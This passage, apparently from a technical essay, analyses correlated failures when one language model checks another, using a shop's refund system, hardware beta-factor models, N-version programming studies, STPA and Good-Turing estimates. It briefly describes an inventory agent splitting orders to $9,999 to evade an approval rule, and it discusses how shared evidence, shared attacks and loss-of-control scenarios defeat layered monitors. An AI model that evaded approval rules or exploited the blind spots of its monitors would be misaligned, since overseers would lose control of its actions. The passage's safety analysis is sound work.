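The AND gate in the refund tree depends on the chance that the second model approves a wrong refund once the first has proposed it. The tree has used 0.004 for this, the second model's error rate over all requests. But the rate should come only from requests where the first model proposed a wrong refund, and those probably aren't typical. If the second model approved a quarter of these wrong refunds, about 1,000 per million requests would go out instead of 16.

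### The beta factor

Hardware engineers have the same problem with backup parts. Two pumps may stand in a room that floods, or run on the same contaminated fuel. The usual correction is the *beta-factor model*, which assumes that a share β of each part's failures comes from causes that disable both parts, while the rest happen separately. If each part fails with probability p, then

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

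When β is 0, this gives p², as under independence. When β is 1, it gives p, and the backup adds nothing.

Suppose each pump fails on 1 demand in 1,000. Independent pumps would both fail on 1 demand in a million. If β is 5 percent, both fail on about 51 demands in a million, and nearly all of that comes from the first term. The first term still dominates with better pumps, because halving p halves the first term but quarters the second. Engineers estimate β from failure records or from checklists of what the parts share, such as a room, a power supply or a maintenance crew. For hardware, they commonly use 1 to 10 percent.

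### Requests that are hard for both models

Nobody has a table of β values for language models, but the shop can work one out if it knows how much harder some requests are than others. The reasoning comes from Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, who considered programs that different people write to the same specification. Let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose programs fail on input x. If two programmers work without any contact, the chance that both programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over the operational profile, this becomes

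P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty changes from one input to another, and it is zero only if every input that occurs is equally hard. Two programs can therefore err independently on each given input and still fail together more often than the product of their average failure rates. A failure of the first program is evidence that the input is hard, which makes a failure of the second more likely.

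In the earlier example with two kinds of request, the first model wrongly proposed a refund on 0.1 percent of easy requests and 30 percent of hard ones, and 1 percent of requests were hard. If the second model has the same error rates and finds the same requests hard, then

P(both err) = 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.3² ≈ 0.0009

Each model's average error rate is still about 0.004, so if their errors were independent, both would fail together with probability 0.000016. With the payment tool included, the probability of the top event rises from 0.000017 to 0.000902, about 53 times as high. That is 902 wrong refunds per million against a target of 10. Solving the beta-factor formula for these figures gives a β of about 0.22. The second model still stops 77 percent of the first one's mistakes, compared with 99.6 percent in the original tree.

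The same two error rates are compatible with very different results:

| How the two models' errors are related | Both wrong, per million requests |
|---|---|
| Each model finds a different 1 percent of requests hard | 7 |
| The errors are independent | 16 |
| Both find the same 1 percent hard but err separately on each request | 901 |
| The second model repeats every error of the first | 3,990 |

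If a second copy of the first model always failed on the same messages as the first, the figure would be close to 3,990. The figure of 7 is lower than it would be if the two models failed independently, because each model does well on the messages that the other tends to fail on.

Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation number could describe shared errors, because their probability varies with the input. In the refund system, for example, β is about 0.07 in a quiet period, when 0.1 percent of requests are hard, and about 0.28 during the carrier strike, when 10 percent are. A shop that used the quiet-period value during the strike would underestimate joint failures by a factor of three.

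### Students and coding agents

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software more reliable with *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote on the outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing them with each other. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After passing 200 random tests, every program ran on a million more, and Knight and Leveson compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

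Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed together. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 tests, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of those too. If their failures were independent, the two would probably have had none in common.

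More than one student made the same mistake when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. The points do if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but these students forgot the 180. The mistake made one program fail 231 tests and another fail 37, all of which were among the 231. But programs with the same mistake don't always fail on the same tests. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and there were only eight tests on which this made more than one program fail.

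Knight and Leveson didn't think an unclear specification caused the correlated failures, since they had rewritten it to remove ambiguities found in an earlier experiment. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor changes to the programmers' working environment would do little to prevent them.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 opening tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs had failed independently.

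That gap looks smaller than the one in 1986, but the count includes each test only once, however many programs fail on it. The published totals are consistent with 18 programs all failing the same 419 tests. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. This requires finding the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be far larger when the points are nearly in line. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three programming languages.

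Ron and colleagues also simulated a majority vote for every possible trio of programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 per million tests for one program to 131 for a trio, and 68 percent of trios never failed, compared with 56 percent of single programs. They conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful strategy despite the correlation. The averages overstate the benefit, though, because most of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program. That program failed 10,469 times, and without it the single-program average would be about 173. A trio still fails when two of its members make the circle mistake, because they outvote the third.

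### Models that agree on the wrong answer

Both experiments used a single problem. In July 2026, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five programming languages and three prompt styles (*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*). They simulated majority votes and scored the gain in reliability against the gain that independent failures would have given. A score of 1 means voting achieved all of that gain, and 0 means it achieved none.

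| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |

With five programs, average reliability rose from 0.88 to 0.91, but it would have reached roughly 0.95 if the programs had failed independently. Mixing models helped much more than mixing prompt styles, which raised the score for three programs only from 0.41 to 0.44. No combination was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98 alone. The best pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.97.

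These models are smaller or older than the strongest ones now available, and Nogueira and colleagues left out problems that nearly every program solved or nearly every program failed. Their independence calculation also treats all the tests for a problem as equally hard, so some of the shortfall comes from the varying difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. The shop should count that part too, because a request that is hard for both models costs it money whatever the reason.

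When two programs give different wrong answers, a harness can at least detect the disagreement. The refund models only approve or decline, so if both are wrong about a refund the shop doesn't owe, they both approve it and there is no disagreement to detect. In September 2026, Tieman and Markou measured how often 38 models chose the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks, in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They corrected for the agreement expected by chance, taking into account that some wrong answers attract most models. Their score is 0 when two models agree on wrong answers no more than chance predicts and 1 when they agree as much as possible.

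They also looked for a way to predict which models would fail together. Each model wrote 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They then measured how well responses from two models compressed as one file, because texts with similar patterns take up less space together than unrelated texts. After they removed the effect of character frequency, the most similar pairs of models had an average shared-failure score of 0.167, compared with 0.086 for the least similar. Similarity in meaning barely predicted shared failures, with scores of 0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the least similar.

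The shop could use this to pick a reviewer without inspecting either model's internals. But even the least similar pairs agreed more than chance predicts, and Tieman and Markou haven't yet tested whether choosing models this way makes a system more reliable.

### Shared evidence

Models trained on similar data may have learned the same mistakes. Two models can also fail together because both receive the same false information, and using different weights or training data does little to prevent this. In the refund system, the lookup may give both models the wrong order record. More commonly, a customer lies about a broken lamp, and both models receive the same story with no way to inspect the lamp.

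He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, propose counting the smallest number of faults at the source that could reach enough reviewers to authorize an action. In fault tree terms, this is the size of the smallest cut set when the tree includes the reviewers' evidence. If three reviewers read one database and two must approve, the number is 1, whichever models they run on. If each reads a separate database, it is 2. He and Yu prove that adding reviewers cannot raise this number if the required number of approvals stays the same.

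They illustrate this with a simulation in which one source contains false information and three reviewers vote on unsafe actions:

| Reviewers | Sources | Approved when two must agree | Approved when all three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, three times | One, corrupted | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Three different models | One, corrupted | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| One model, three times | Three, one corrupted | 6.7% | 0.1% |
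| Three different models | Three, one corrupted | 6.7% | 0.1% |

He and Yu programmed each reviewer to be fooled with a set probability and used no language models. Because this comparison left out faults that copies of one model would share, it can't show that separate sources matter more than separate models. It does show that voting helps little when every reviewer reads the same false record.

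He and Yu have published 120 tasks for testing real models. In one, an agent proposes to delete a copy of a database. A monitoring service wrongly reports that nobody is using the copy, while the network logs and the database's status show active connections. Three reviewers who see only the monitoring service have no reason to object. In the simulation, separate sources also raised the rate of disagreement among reviewers from 26 to 91 percent of cases, so a harness could stop and ask a person whenever they disagree.

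Instructions and definitions can also be corrupted evidence. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes a project that compared two catalogues of objects in orbit. Two programs in different languages calculated every published number, and the system stopped if they disagreed. They agreed on all seven numbers, but three were wrong. For example, both programs reported that the catalogues disagreed about whether 932 objects were still in orbit, when the correct number was about 220. Both had imported the same list of status codes, which gave the wrong meaning for codes such as "docked". The programs counted the Gemini 8 spacecraft as a disagreement because one catalogue ended its record at a docking and the other recorded its landing.

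Rovai then asked three Claude models to write a separate check of that number. Of 75 attempts, 72 produced 932 again. When the request included the catalogue's own definitions of the codes, 29 of 30 attempts produced 932. This was one error and one family of models, but the refund shop could fail in the same way. If its prompt gives the return period as 60 days instead of 30, both models will use the wrong period, and so will any test that takes its correct answers from the prompt.

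### Whether correlated layers are worth having

AI developers often rely on several imperfect safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses, an approach known as *defence in depth*. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give the case for this approach and the main objection to it. If ten safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time and fail independently, all ten fail together once in 10 billion times. If they always fail together, the chance that all ten fail is still 10 percent.

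Real safeguards probably fall between these extremes. Suppose each safeguard still fails on 10 percent of attacks overall, but 1 percent of attacks defeat every safeguard and the safeguards err independently on the rest.

| Safeguards | Independent | 1 percent of attacks defeat all | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.1 |
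| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.010 | 0.1 |

In the middle column, the second and third safeguards cut the risk to about a ninth, which may well justify adding them. The other seven add almost nothing, because they don't stop the attacks that defeat every safeguard. An adversary who discovers one of those attacks will repeat it, so their share of all attacks will rise above 1 percent.

The result is similar for the refund system. Adding a third model with the same error rates and the same hard requests reduces joint errors from 901 to 270 per million. That is a real improvement, but much smaller than the 250-fold reduction expected from multiplying by 0.004. Knight and Leveson likewise concluded that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it was useless.

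Correlated layers do harm when people multiply their failure probabilities as if the layers were independent, then rely on the result. Knight and Leveson report arguments that each version could be allowed to be less reliable if several of them voted, and a suggestion that companies could buy the versions by mail from hobbyists. A shop that switched both its refund models to cheaper ones because it thought two checks were enough would be making the same mistake.

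Dung and Mai compare seven techniques for making AI systems safe against seven conditions that might defeat them. They judge that reinforcement learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and training a strong model on a weaker one's judgments are vulnerable to almost all the same conditions, since developers apply all three to a model in much the same way. Other techniques, such as changing a model's internal activity directly, have different weaknesses. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they assess whether a condition might defeat a technique but not how often, so nobody can calculate a joint failure probability from their results. They argue that research should often give priority to a less reliable technique if it fails in different circumstances from the rest.

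### Designs that reduce the overlap

Suppose the shop replaces the second model with a check that misses one wrong proposal in five, whether the request is easy or hard. About 800 wrong refunds per million requests then get through, compared with 901 with the second model. The second model lets more through, even though it errs on only 0.4 percent of all requests, because it tends to err on the same kinds of requests as the first.

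The most valuable change is probably to give the second model different evidence, such as the carrier's delivery scan or a photograph of the broken lamp, instead of the record and story that the first model read. A dishonest customer can fake a photograph, but must then deceive the shop with both the story and the photograph.

A fixed rule is also useful because a persuasive message has no effect on it. The rule still needs its own source of information, such as the carrier's answer. Otherwise, one wrong record could cause the rule and both models to fail.

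Combining different models helps less than it could, and the gain depends on which models are combined. In tests by Nogueira and colleagues, votes that combined GPT-OSS with Gemini-2.0-flash achieved 59 percent of the possible gain with three programs and 69 percent with five, while some pairs of weak models gained almost nothing. Giving the same model a different prompt or role is easy but seems to make little difference.

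The shop can also send all the hard requests to an employee. The two models and the payment tool together would then cause only about 2 wrong refunds per million, because the remaining requests are equally easy. The employee would become the main risk, since wrongly paying 1 percent of the hard requests would add 100 wrong refunds per million. To meet the shop's target, the employee would have to wrongly pay fewer than 0.08 percent of them.

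A system with two models also needs a rule for what to do when they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe Swedish railway signals that turned red when two programs gave different results. Similarly, the refund system pays only if both models approve. This protects the shop's money, but every extra check adds another chance of refusing a customer who is owed a refund.

### Showing what remains in the tree

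Where the team knows a shared cause, it should give the cause its own event, as it did with the lookup. The rest of the overlap needs an event too, with a probability of β × p. Here is the tree for the two models with the same hard requests:

```
The system pays a refund the shop does not owe            [OR]
 |
 |-- Both models accept a wrong refund                    [OR]
 |     |-- R: lookup returns the wrong record             measured separately
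 |     |-- K: the same difficulty defeats both models     0.00089
 |     |-- The models err separately                      [AND]
 |           |-- A: first model                           0.0031
 |           |-- B: second model                          0.0031
 |
 |-- C: payment tool fault                                0.000001
```

K is a cut set with one member, so the tree now shows that the two models can act as a single point of failure. Leaving R aside, K accounts for about 99 percent of the total. An engineer can't repair K directly, but when the team learns that most of these errors come from one cause, such as false claims of damage, it should give that cause a separate event and reduce K accordingly. It should also recalculate K if the mix of requests changes or a provider updates either model. With three or more language models, the beta-factor model overestimates the chance that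 they all fail together, because it assumes that a shared cause defeats all of them. The team can avoid this by drawing one branch for easy requests and another for hard ones, each with its own error rates.

Until the shop has measured the overlap, it should report the whole range, from 17 wrong refunds per million if β is 0 to 3,991 if β is 1. The shop can narrow this range by giving the second model wrong proposals that the first has made. The second model will approve about 0.4 in every 100 if the models err independently, but about 23 with the shared hard requests, so a hundred cases are enough to detect a large overlap.

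Showing that the overlap is small takes far more data. To meet the target of 10 wrong refunds per million, the second model may approve at most 0.225 percent of the first one's mistakes. To show this by the 3/n rule, it would have to reject about 1,330 of them in a row. The first model makes 4 mistakes in 1,000 requests, so the shop would have to check about 330,000 requests to find that many, slightly more than if it had tested the whole system directly. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli reach a similar conclusion about life-critical software, which has far stricter limits. They argue that no experiment could justify assuming that separate versions of such software fail independently.

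## Can the list of failures ever be complete?

The refund shop could measure every probability in its fault tree correctly and still lose money to a failure missing from the tree. The classes defined at the harness boundary cover every possible output, but only because one of them, "permitted but not owed", includes every wrong refund regardless of cause. To prevent failures, the shop has to know their causes. Critics of FMEA and fault trees argue, for three separate reasons, that nobody can list every cause for a language model: a general-purpose model has no fixed set of uses, new types of failure keep appearing, and harm can occur when no part has failed.

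### No fixed set of uses

In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the probability of a nuclear accident. As Jackson and colleagues explain, the method suits systems whose possible failures engineers can specify in advance. A reactor does one job in one building, whereas a general-purpose model may both draft contracts and plan chemistry experiments, and each use can fail in ways that the other can't.

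Leaving a route to harm out of a fault tree makes the estimate of total risk too low. Jackson and colleagues say that many current methods may therefore give only lower bounds on the risk. A lower bound can show that a system is too dangerous, or help a team decide which safeguard to buy first, but it can't show that a system is safe enough. They also say that nobody has an objective test for whether a set of scenarios is sufficient. Coverage is incomplete even in cybersecurity, which has well-established catalogues of attacks.

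The shop can still count its wrong refunds. An estimate of the probability of a catastrophe that hasn't happened depends much more on the list of failures, because there are no cases to count.

Khlaaf thinks the task is intractable mainly because people assess models without saying where and how anyone will use them. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, rather than aircraft in general. Khlaaf proposes doing the same for AI with an *operational design domain*, a description of the conditions in which a system is designed to work. The idea comes from self-driving vehicles, where a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm.

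Khlaaf's version has five categories. Here they are with entries for the refund system.

| Category | What it covers | Refund system |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The area of use | Refunds on this shop's own orders |
| Users and agents | Everyone who uses, builds, oversees or is affected by the system | Customers, reviewers, the model's provider |
| Vector | Where harm can enter or spread | Messages, order records, the payment tool |
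| Protected characteristics | Groups that the system might treat worse | Customers writing in a second language |
| Assets | What the organisation could lose | Money, customer data |

The team then goes through the combinations and asks what could go wrong in each. In one of Khlaaf's examples, the application is health, the vector is training data and the characteristic is race. The hazard is that a skin cancer classifier misses cancers on darker skin because its training images didn't represent those patients. A team that started from the parts of the classifier could easily overlook this because every part would be working.

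Restricting the domain shortens the search for failures. Khlaaf's sample lists contain 17 areas of application and 19 protected characteristics, so these two categories alone give 323 combinations for a model that can be used in any of these areas and 19 for a model restricted to one area.

Narrowing the domain doesn't make the model's inputs less varied, because a customer can still type anything into the refund form. The harness therefore has to enforce the domain through permissions. If the model can only propose a refund on the customer's own order, a strange message can still cause a failure, but it can't make the model delete a database.

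Restricting the domain works much less well for an agent meant to be general, because a domain of "any task a person does on a computer" excludes almost nothing. Khlaaf would require a separate risk assessment for each intended use, so a company might approve the agent for scheduling and expense claims and block everything else. The company would then lose the tasks that nobody foresaw, which may be why it wanted a general agent. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) limits its method to agents with a specific task because precise safety requirements are hard to write for anything broader. Restriction works well for the refund system, but restricting a general agent amounts to building a different product.

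### Failures of types not yet seen

Even in a narrow domain, the shop will keep finding new causes of failure. Suppose it has sorted 200 wrong proposals by cause, and 12 of the causes appear exactly once. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next failure will be of a new type is

P(new type) ≈ types seen exactly once / failures observed = 12 / 200 = 0.06

About 6 percent of further failures will therefore be of types the shop hasn't seen. Alan Turing devised the estimate while working to break the German Enigma code in the Second World War, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) recounts that Turing had a simple justification, which Good later forgot. One explanation is that any of the 200 failures could have come last. The last failure would have been new to the shop only if no other failure had the same cause, which is true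 of 12 of the 200.

If this estimate is right, the shop doesn't need a complete list. The first model makes about 400 wrong proposals in 100,000 requests, so about 24 of them will be of unseen types. The shop can enter that figure in its fault tree as "other". But the estimate doesn't cover how much harm these new types do. All 24 could be ordinary overpayments, or one could expose every customer's address.

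Two hundred failures are also too few for a firm guarantee. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a bound on the error for N independent observations. At 95 percent confidence, it is

error ≤ 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / N)

For N = 200, this bound is about 0.36, so the true share of new types could be anywhere from 0 to 42 percent. The bound holds for any mix of types, and the actual error is usually smaller. To get the guaranteed error down to 3 percentage points, the shop would need nearly 29,000 failures and would have to check about 7 million requests to find them.

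The estimate also depends on how the shop defines a type. If it puts all 12 rare causes in one row called "miscellaneous", no type appears exactly once and the estimate falls to zero. If it separates false claims about lamps from false claims about chairs, the estimate rises. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests a practical definition, in which a failure is new if the developer's existing fixes wouldn't prevent it.

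Li and colleagues use the idea to tell a developer when to stop testing. They estimate the chance that the next session with the system will produce a new type of failure. To guard against stopping on a lucky result, they construct an upper bound on this chance that stays valid however often the developer checks it.

The method works like a series of bets made by a gambler. To test whether the chance of a new type could be as high as 1 percent, the gambler bets that each session will have none. In the simplest version, each session without a new type multiplies the gambler's money by 1.01, and a session with one multiplies it by 0.01. If the true chance is 1 percent or more, these bets make no profit on average, and the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting sum. About 300 sessions in a row without a new type would bring the gambler to that level, so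 the developer could then rule out a chance of 1 percent or more with 95 percent confidence, which agrees with the 3/n rule. One new type would nearly bankrupt this gambler, so the full method averages over many bet sizes and starting points.

On records of people using coding agents, the method gave tighter bounds than a standard Good-Turing bound, even one that allows only a single look at the data. Li and colleagues also extend the method to tests in which a language model does some of the labelling.

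All of this assumes that the system and its mix of tasks stay the same. If they do, the chance of a new type of failure provably never rises as testing continues, and it eventually approaches zero. If the provider replaces the model, the proof no longer applies. The new version might avoid most of the old mistakes and make half of its errors in ways the shop has never seen, while the estimate from the old records would still be 6 percent. An agent that learns from earlier customers can change in the same way without a new version. Dishonest customers can change too, because they give up a trick when it stops working and look for another.

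The shop's own repairs also raise the share of failures that are of new types. Suppose it fixes the causes of three quarters of its failures and nothing else changes. Wrong proposals fall from 400 to 100 in 100,000 requests, but the 24 of unseen types remain, so their share of failures rises from 6 to 24 percent even though they are no more common than before. An engineer who tracked only this share would think the system was becoming less predictable, so it is better to measure new types per session, as Li and colleagues do.

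The method can correct for differences between test tasks and real ones only if the developer knows what those differences are.

A failure type can also be known but too rare to measure. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good-Turing approach from situations with no data to situations with less than a required amount. The shop could require 50 checked examples of each kind of request and send any kind with fewer to an employee. This is probably more useful than the basic estimate, because it gives the harness a rule for handling requests with little data.

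### Harm without a failed part

In an example from Reid and colleagues, a shop has an inventory agent that must keep products available and a cash-flow agent that must minimize the money tied up in unsold goods.

When a product occasionally sells out, the inventory agent orders three months of extra stock. This ties up cash, so the cash-flow agent delays the orders. The inventory agent then marks every order as critical, and the cash-flow agent starts requiring the finance chief to approve any order above $10,000. The inventory agent responds by splitting its large orders into purchases of $9,999. The shop loses its bulk discounts and has too little stock on some days and too much on others, even though both agents meet their targets.

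The trouble started when one agent raised its orders and the other delayed them, while both were doing their jobs. Only later did the inventory agent split orders to avoid an approval rule, which an engineer might call a failure. An engineer could also draw a fault tree for the lost profit, since a tree can include normal events as well as failures, but would first have to think of how the two agents might interact. An FMEA wouldn't prompt that thought, because it lists the ways each part can fail to do its job.

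The refund system could have the same problem. Suppose the shop adds an agent that sends replacements for lost parcels, and the shop's policy allows a customer a refund or a replacement, but not both. The refund models approve a refund on Monday, and the new agent sends a replacement the same afternoon. Each decision is correct given the information in its prompt, but the customer gets both.

### STPA on one refund

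The usual reply to this argument is to use a different method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Based on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, STPA treats an accident as a loss of control instead of a chain of broken parts. It has four steps, applied here to the double payment.

The team defines the losses and hazards. A *loss* is an outcome that the people responsible won't accept, such as the shop losing money or a customer not getting money the shop owes. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to a loss in bad conditions. One hazard here is that the system compensates a customer twice for the same order. The team turns this hazard into a constraint that the system must compensate each order at most once.

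The team identifies the controllers, which may be people, programs or models, and draws a control structure that shows the commands they give and the feedback they get.

```
Employee in charge of refunds
 |  down: refund policy, order to suspend refunds
 |  up:   complaints, monthly losses
 |
The two refund models
 |  down: approve a refund
 |  up:   order record, customer's message
 |
Harness and payment tool
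 |  down: send the money
 |  up:   confirmation from the bank
 |
Customer's account
```

Each controller also has a *process model*, the information it holds about what it controls. For the refund models, this is mostly the contents of the prompt. The diagram already shows a gap, because the models receive no feedback about replacements.

**Identify unsafe control actions.** The team takes each command and considers four ways it could be unsafe.

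| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The parcel is lost and the models don't approve a refund |
| Somebody gives it when it causes harm | The models approve a refund for a parcel that arrived |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The models approve a refund after the shop has sent a replacement |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | An employee suspends refunds during a fault and leaves them off for a week |

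The last row uses a different command because a single approval has no duration. The other rows resemble the guide words from hazard and operability studies, so this step alone adds little to those guide words.

**Find the loss scenarios.** The team now works round the control loop to find out why the unsafe action could happen or why a safe one could go wrong. For a refund that follows a replacement, there are four places to look:

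- The models have the right information but use it badly. The prompt mentions the replacement, but the policy doesn't rule out paying as well.
- The feedback is missing, late or wrong. The replacement appears in the order record only the next morning.
- The right command doesn't get through. The models cancel the refund, but the payment tool never receives the cancellation.
- The command gets through but doesn't have the expected effect. The tool cancels the payment after the bank has already released the money.

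A simple way to handle the late record is for the harness to lock the order when either agent starts to compensate the customer, so that the other can't. Ordinary code can do this, and the shop doesn't need to know how often either model makes a mistake.

### What STPA has found in AI systems

Doshi and colleagues used STPA on an agent that resolves calendar clashes using three tools, which list events, change them and send email. In their example, a user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent completes its task by moving the meeting, and no tool malfunctions, but it reveals the nature of the treatment when it tells the user's colleagues why the meeting moved.

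They identify what matters to each person the agent affects, and treat the opposite as a loss. Users value privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. Attendees value prompt notice, so another is a late notification. They derive two requirements from these losses and turn them into rules that software outside the model can enforce. The agent must not pass the email tool any information that is private from a recipient, and after an event changes, it must send each attendee one email. The harness can block an action, require it, allow it, or ask the user to confirm it.

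Doshi and colleagues checked the design with Alloy, a program that searches a formal model for ways to violate a requirement. Alloy quickly found leaks when the model left out the design's rules, but once the rules were included it found none in any sequence of steps up to the length it searched. This is strong evidence about the formal model, but a real system, which they hadn't yet built, would also need correct privacy labels on its data.

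In a larger analysis, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) drew on public documents to study a generic AI company that uses its own coding agent. The controllers were a software engineer, a safety and security team, and the agent itself.

| STPA output | Number |
|---|---|
| Losses | 6 |
| Hazards | 8 |
| Control actions | 7 |
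| Unsafe control actions | 22 |
| Loss scenarios | About 250 |
| Types of loss scenario after grouping | 35 |

Of the 35 types, 10 concern a controller that acts badly on accurate information, 9 concern poor feedback, 7 concern commands that don't get through and 9 concern commands that don't have the expected effect. Few involve a broken part. In one that doesn't, a person assumes somebody else is dealing with the problem. In another, the safety team correctly decides to stop the agent, but the company's approval procedure takes too long.

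Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods. With the first, they examined the safety plans that AI companies publish and found four control actions with no named person or team responsible. With the second, they looked at how safeguards could weaken through ordinary use. For example, a company may make many small exceptions to its permissions, each reasonable by itself, and end up with much looser controls than anyone intended. The second method is important because a system could change within months of a team completing an STPA.

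*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to a published argument for the safety of an AI company's research agent. The analysis found technical, human and organisational causes that the company could address in its safety argument. Mylius doesn't claim that only STPA could find them.

The best evidence that the effort is worthwhile comes from outside AI safety. Mylius reports a Google pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and correcting these at the design stage would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result, but the judgement was made in hindsight, and no second team used FMEA on the same service for comparison. In the text-to-image trial described earlier, FMEA and STPA each produced 47 findings.

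### Where STPA has the same problem

STPA also produces lists. For each command the team lists, the four ways it could be unsafe cover nearly everything. But nothing guarantees that the team has listed every command, and the scenarios in the last step are as open-ended as the causes in an FMEA.

One of the coding agent's seven control actions is "execute shell commands", which covers almost anything a person can do by typing instructions to a computer. The analysis gives this action two unsafe forms, not running a command that the task needs and running one that goes beyond the task. The second form includes everything from reading the wrong file to shutting down a server, so, like "permitted but not owed", it is complete but uninformative.

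The results also depend on the diagram. If the shop's team leaves out the replacement agent, the analysis won't cover an order that gets both a refund and a replacement. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts working from the same documents would plausibly draw different structures and find different hazards. They say the method makes such judgements open to inspection but doesn't eliminate them. Being open to inspection is an advantage over an informal discussion, but someone inspecting the diagram can still fail to notice that an agent is missing.

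STPA's coverage is weakest for the kind of system that motivated the argument. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) compiles AI-specific prompts to help analysts find causes at each point in a control loop. It notes that a system can be dangerous even when every component behaves as intended, but its prompts cover a simple system with one controller. It leaves several other kinds for later, including systems with multiple AI agents and systems with no single controller. The inventory and cash-flow agents form a system with both features.

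Using a language model to speed up the work brings further risks. Carlucci and colleagues used one model to write the 250 scenarios, which they then checked, and another to group them. They warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to perform STPA. The hazards include unlogged calls to the model and reports released with unresolved errors. A team that received such a report might well think its analysis was complete.

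STPA gives no probabilities either. It can show that the shop might compensate a customer twice, but not how often. Carlucci and colleagues don't rank their findings because they have no data on how often such events occur. Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the best available guide to severe, unprecedented harms. That is reasonable for a catastrophe, but the shop can count how many of its thousands of past orders had both a refund and a replacement.

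STPA therefore addresses the argument that harm can occur without a failed part, because analysts can use it to work out where to look for such harm. The list it produces can still be incomplete.

### Protection that needs no complete list

Engineers have long protected systems against failures they couldn't predict. The extra strength in a lift cable, for example, protects against kinds of misuse that its designer never imagined. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, draw on a catalogue of more than 100 such strategies from engineering, medicine, finance and other fields. They recommend them for systems built on language models because the usual formula for risk

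R = Σ (frequency of event × harm per event)

requires a list of events to add up, and nobody has a good one. Three of the strategies suit the refund system particularly well.

A *safety margin* limits the damage from any cause. If the shop normally pays about $3,000 in refunds a day, the harness could stop all payments when the day's total reaches $6,000 and wait for an employee. A new trick, a faulty model version or a corrupted database would then cost at most $6,000 before somebody investigated. The shop doesn't have to predict any of these failures, as long as the code that tracks the total doesn't depend on the models.

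*Compartments* keep a failure in one place from spreading. If the refund models can read only the order in question, no mistake they make can reveal another customer's address, whatever the cause of the mistake. Watertight bulkheads in ships and fire doors in buildings work the same way.

A *fail-safe* design puts the system in a safe state when something unexpected happens. For instance, if the harness can't reach the delivery service, it can hold the refund and call an employee. This works only if a safe state exists. Holding a refund for a day is usually harmless, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave the database in worse condition than if the agent had continued.

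With these protections, the shop lists the ways the system can cause harm instead of the causes of failure. This list is much shorter and doesn't change with a new model version, but it can still be incomplete. For example, the daily limit doesn't stop a model from promising a customer a refund in writing, because the promise doesn't go through the payment tool. The shop also has to revise the list whenever it gives the models a new tool.

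The evidence for the catalogue is fairly thin. Gutfraind and Bier cite a project to reduce hallucinations in a system that answers questions from a knowledge base. Reviewers judged 15 percent of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, and the team had already considered or used another 31 percent. This suggests engineers can get ideas from the catalogue, but it doesn't measure how many failures those ideas prevented.

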